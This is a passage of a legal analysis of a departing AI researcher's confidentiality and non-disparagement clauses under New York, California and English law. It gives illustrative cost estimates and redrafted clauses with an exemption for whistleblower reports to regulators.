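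New York is the worst place for her to publish, because a court applying the reasoning in *Denson* would probably uphold clause 2. She could still argue that taking $2 million for one blog post is a penalty, which New York courts do not enforce. The company would reply that she resigned and chose to speak, and that the employee choice doctrine lets it keep the equity. Courts developed that doctrine for people who join competitors, so a judge could refuse to extend it to people who criticize a former employer.

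### What the risk costs her

Suppose her lawyer tells her that the clause is probably void and that she has a 10 per cent chance of losing. All the figures in this calculation are invented:

- The average cost of the risk to her equity is 10 per cent of $2 million, or $200,000.
- Her legal fees are $150,000, whether she wins or loses.
- The expected cost of speaking is therefore $350,000.

This assumes the company is certain to fight. If the chance is one in four, the expected cost falls to $87,500. An assurance that the company does not plan to enforce the clause may lower that chance, but she can still lose just as much if the company changes its mind.

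An average also understates the risk for someone whose wealth is mostly equity. If equity made up 85 per cent of the researcher's net worth, as it did for Daniel Kokotajlo's family, she would have about $2.35 million in total, and about $200,000 left if she lost the case and paid her lawyers. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, speaking is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $617,000.

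In England, the loser pays most of the winner's costs. If each side spends $150,000 and the winner recovers two-thirds of that, the case costs her $50,000 if she wins and $2.25 million if she loses, including the equity. The expected cost is $270,000. The English rule makes a strong case cheaper on average but a defeat more expensive.

Real employees have faced sums of this size. In *Brown*, an arbitrator awarded the employer more than $2 million before the appeal court held the award void, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Quant Firm Employee’s Noncompete Suit Revived in California* (2020).

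The company risks much less. California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. She could also sue for damages, and SB 53 allows a court to award her legal fees if she wins. Once she showed that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These rules would help her in a dispute over the report to the attorney general, but not over the blog post.

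### Clauses that would probably survive

The company could replace clauses 1 and 2 with these:

1. "The Employee shall not disclose the Company's trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Trade secrets do not include public information or the Employee's general skill and knowledge."
2. "During the employment and for one year afterwards, the Employee shall not publish any statement about the Company that the Employee knows to be false."

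It should add one sentence that applies to both clauses: "These clauses do not prevent the Employee from making a protected disclosure, or from reporting a suspected breach of law or a danger to the public, in confidence, to any regulator, legislator or government body that assesses AI systems."

**Limiting clause 1 to trade secrets** brings it into line with what English law lets an employer protect after the job ends. Excluding general skill and knowledge matters most in California, where the court in *Brown* accepted a "properly drawn confidentiality agreement which preserves an employee's right to compete". A company that also wants to protect dangerous technical information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, should use a separate clause, so that a court could strike it out without affecting clause 1.

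**False statements only.** The company has no good reason to stop an employee from telling the truth. The words "knows to be false" also protect her if she makes an honest mistake, which a simple ban on false statements would not. Defamation law would still give the company a remedy for some careless falsehoods.

**A time limit.** Clause 1 needs no fixed term because it stops applying to information that is no longer secret. Clause 2 lasts for a year after she leaves, when people are most likely to assume she has current inside knowledge. A court might also uphold a longer ban on deliberate lies, but the company would gain little from it.

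**An exemption for official reports.** The contract in *P14*, quoted in the judgment on The National Archives website, exempted protected disclosures, but that would not clearly cover a report to the AI Security Institute. The new sentence covers such a report without requiring her to check a list of prescribed persons, and the words "in confidence" give the company some assurance about its secrets. An American version should also mention the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials, so that the company keeps all its remedies under the federal act.

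Under the new clauses, she still could not give a rival the training method. But in all three places she could report the test results to the institute or the official body and publish her blog post. The full results could still be a trade secret, so giving them to a newspaper might cost her the $2 million under clause 4. She could tell the newspaper that the model had failed a biological weapons test, as long as she left out the scores and the methods.
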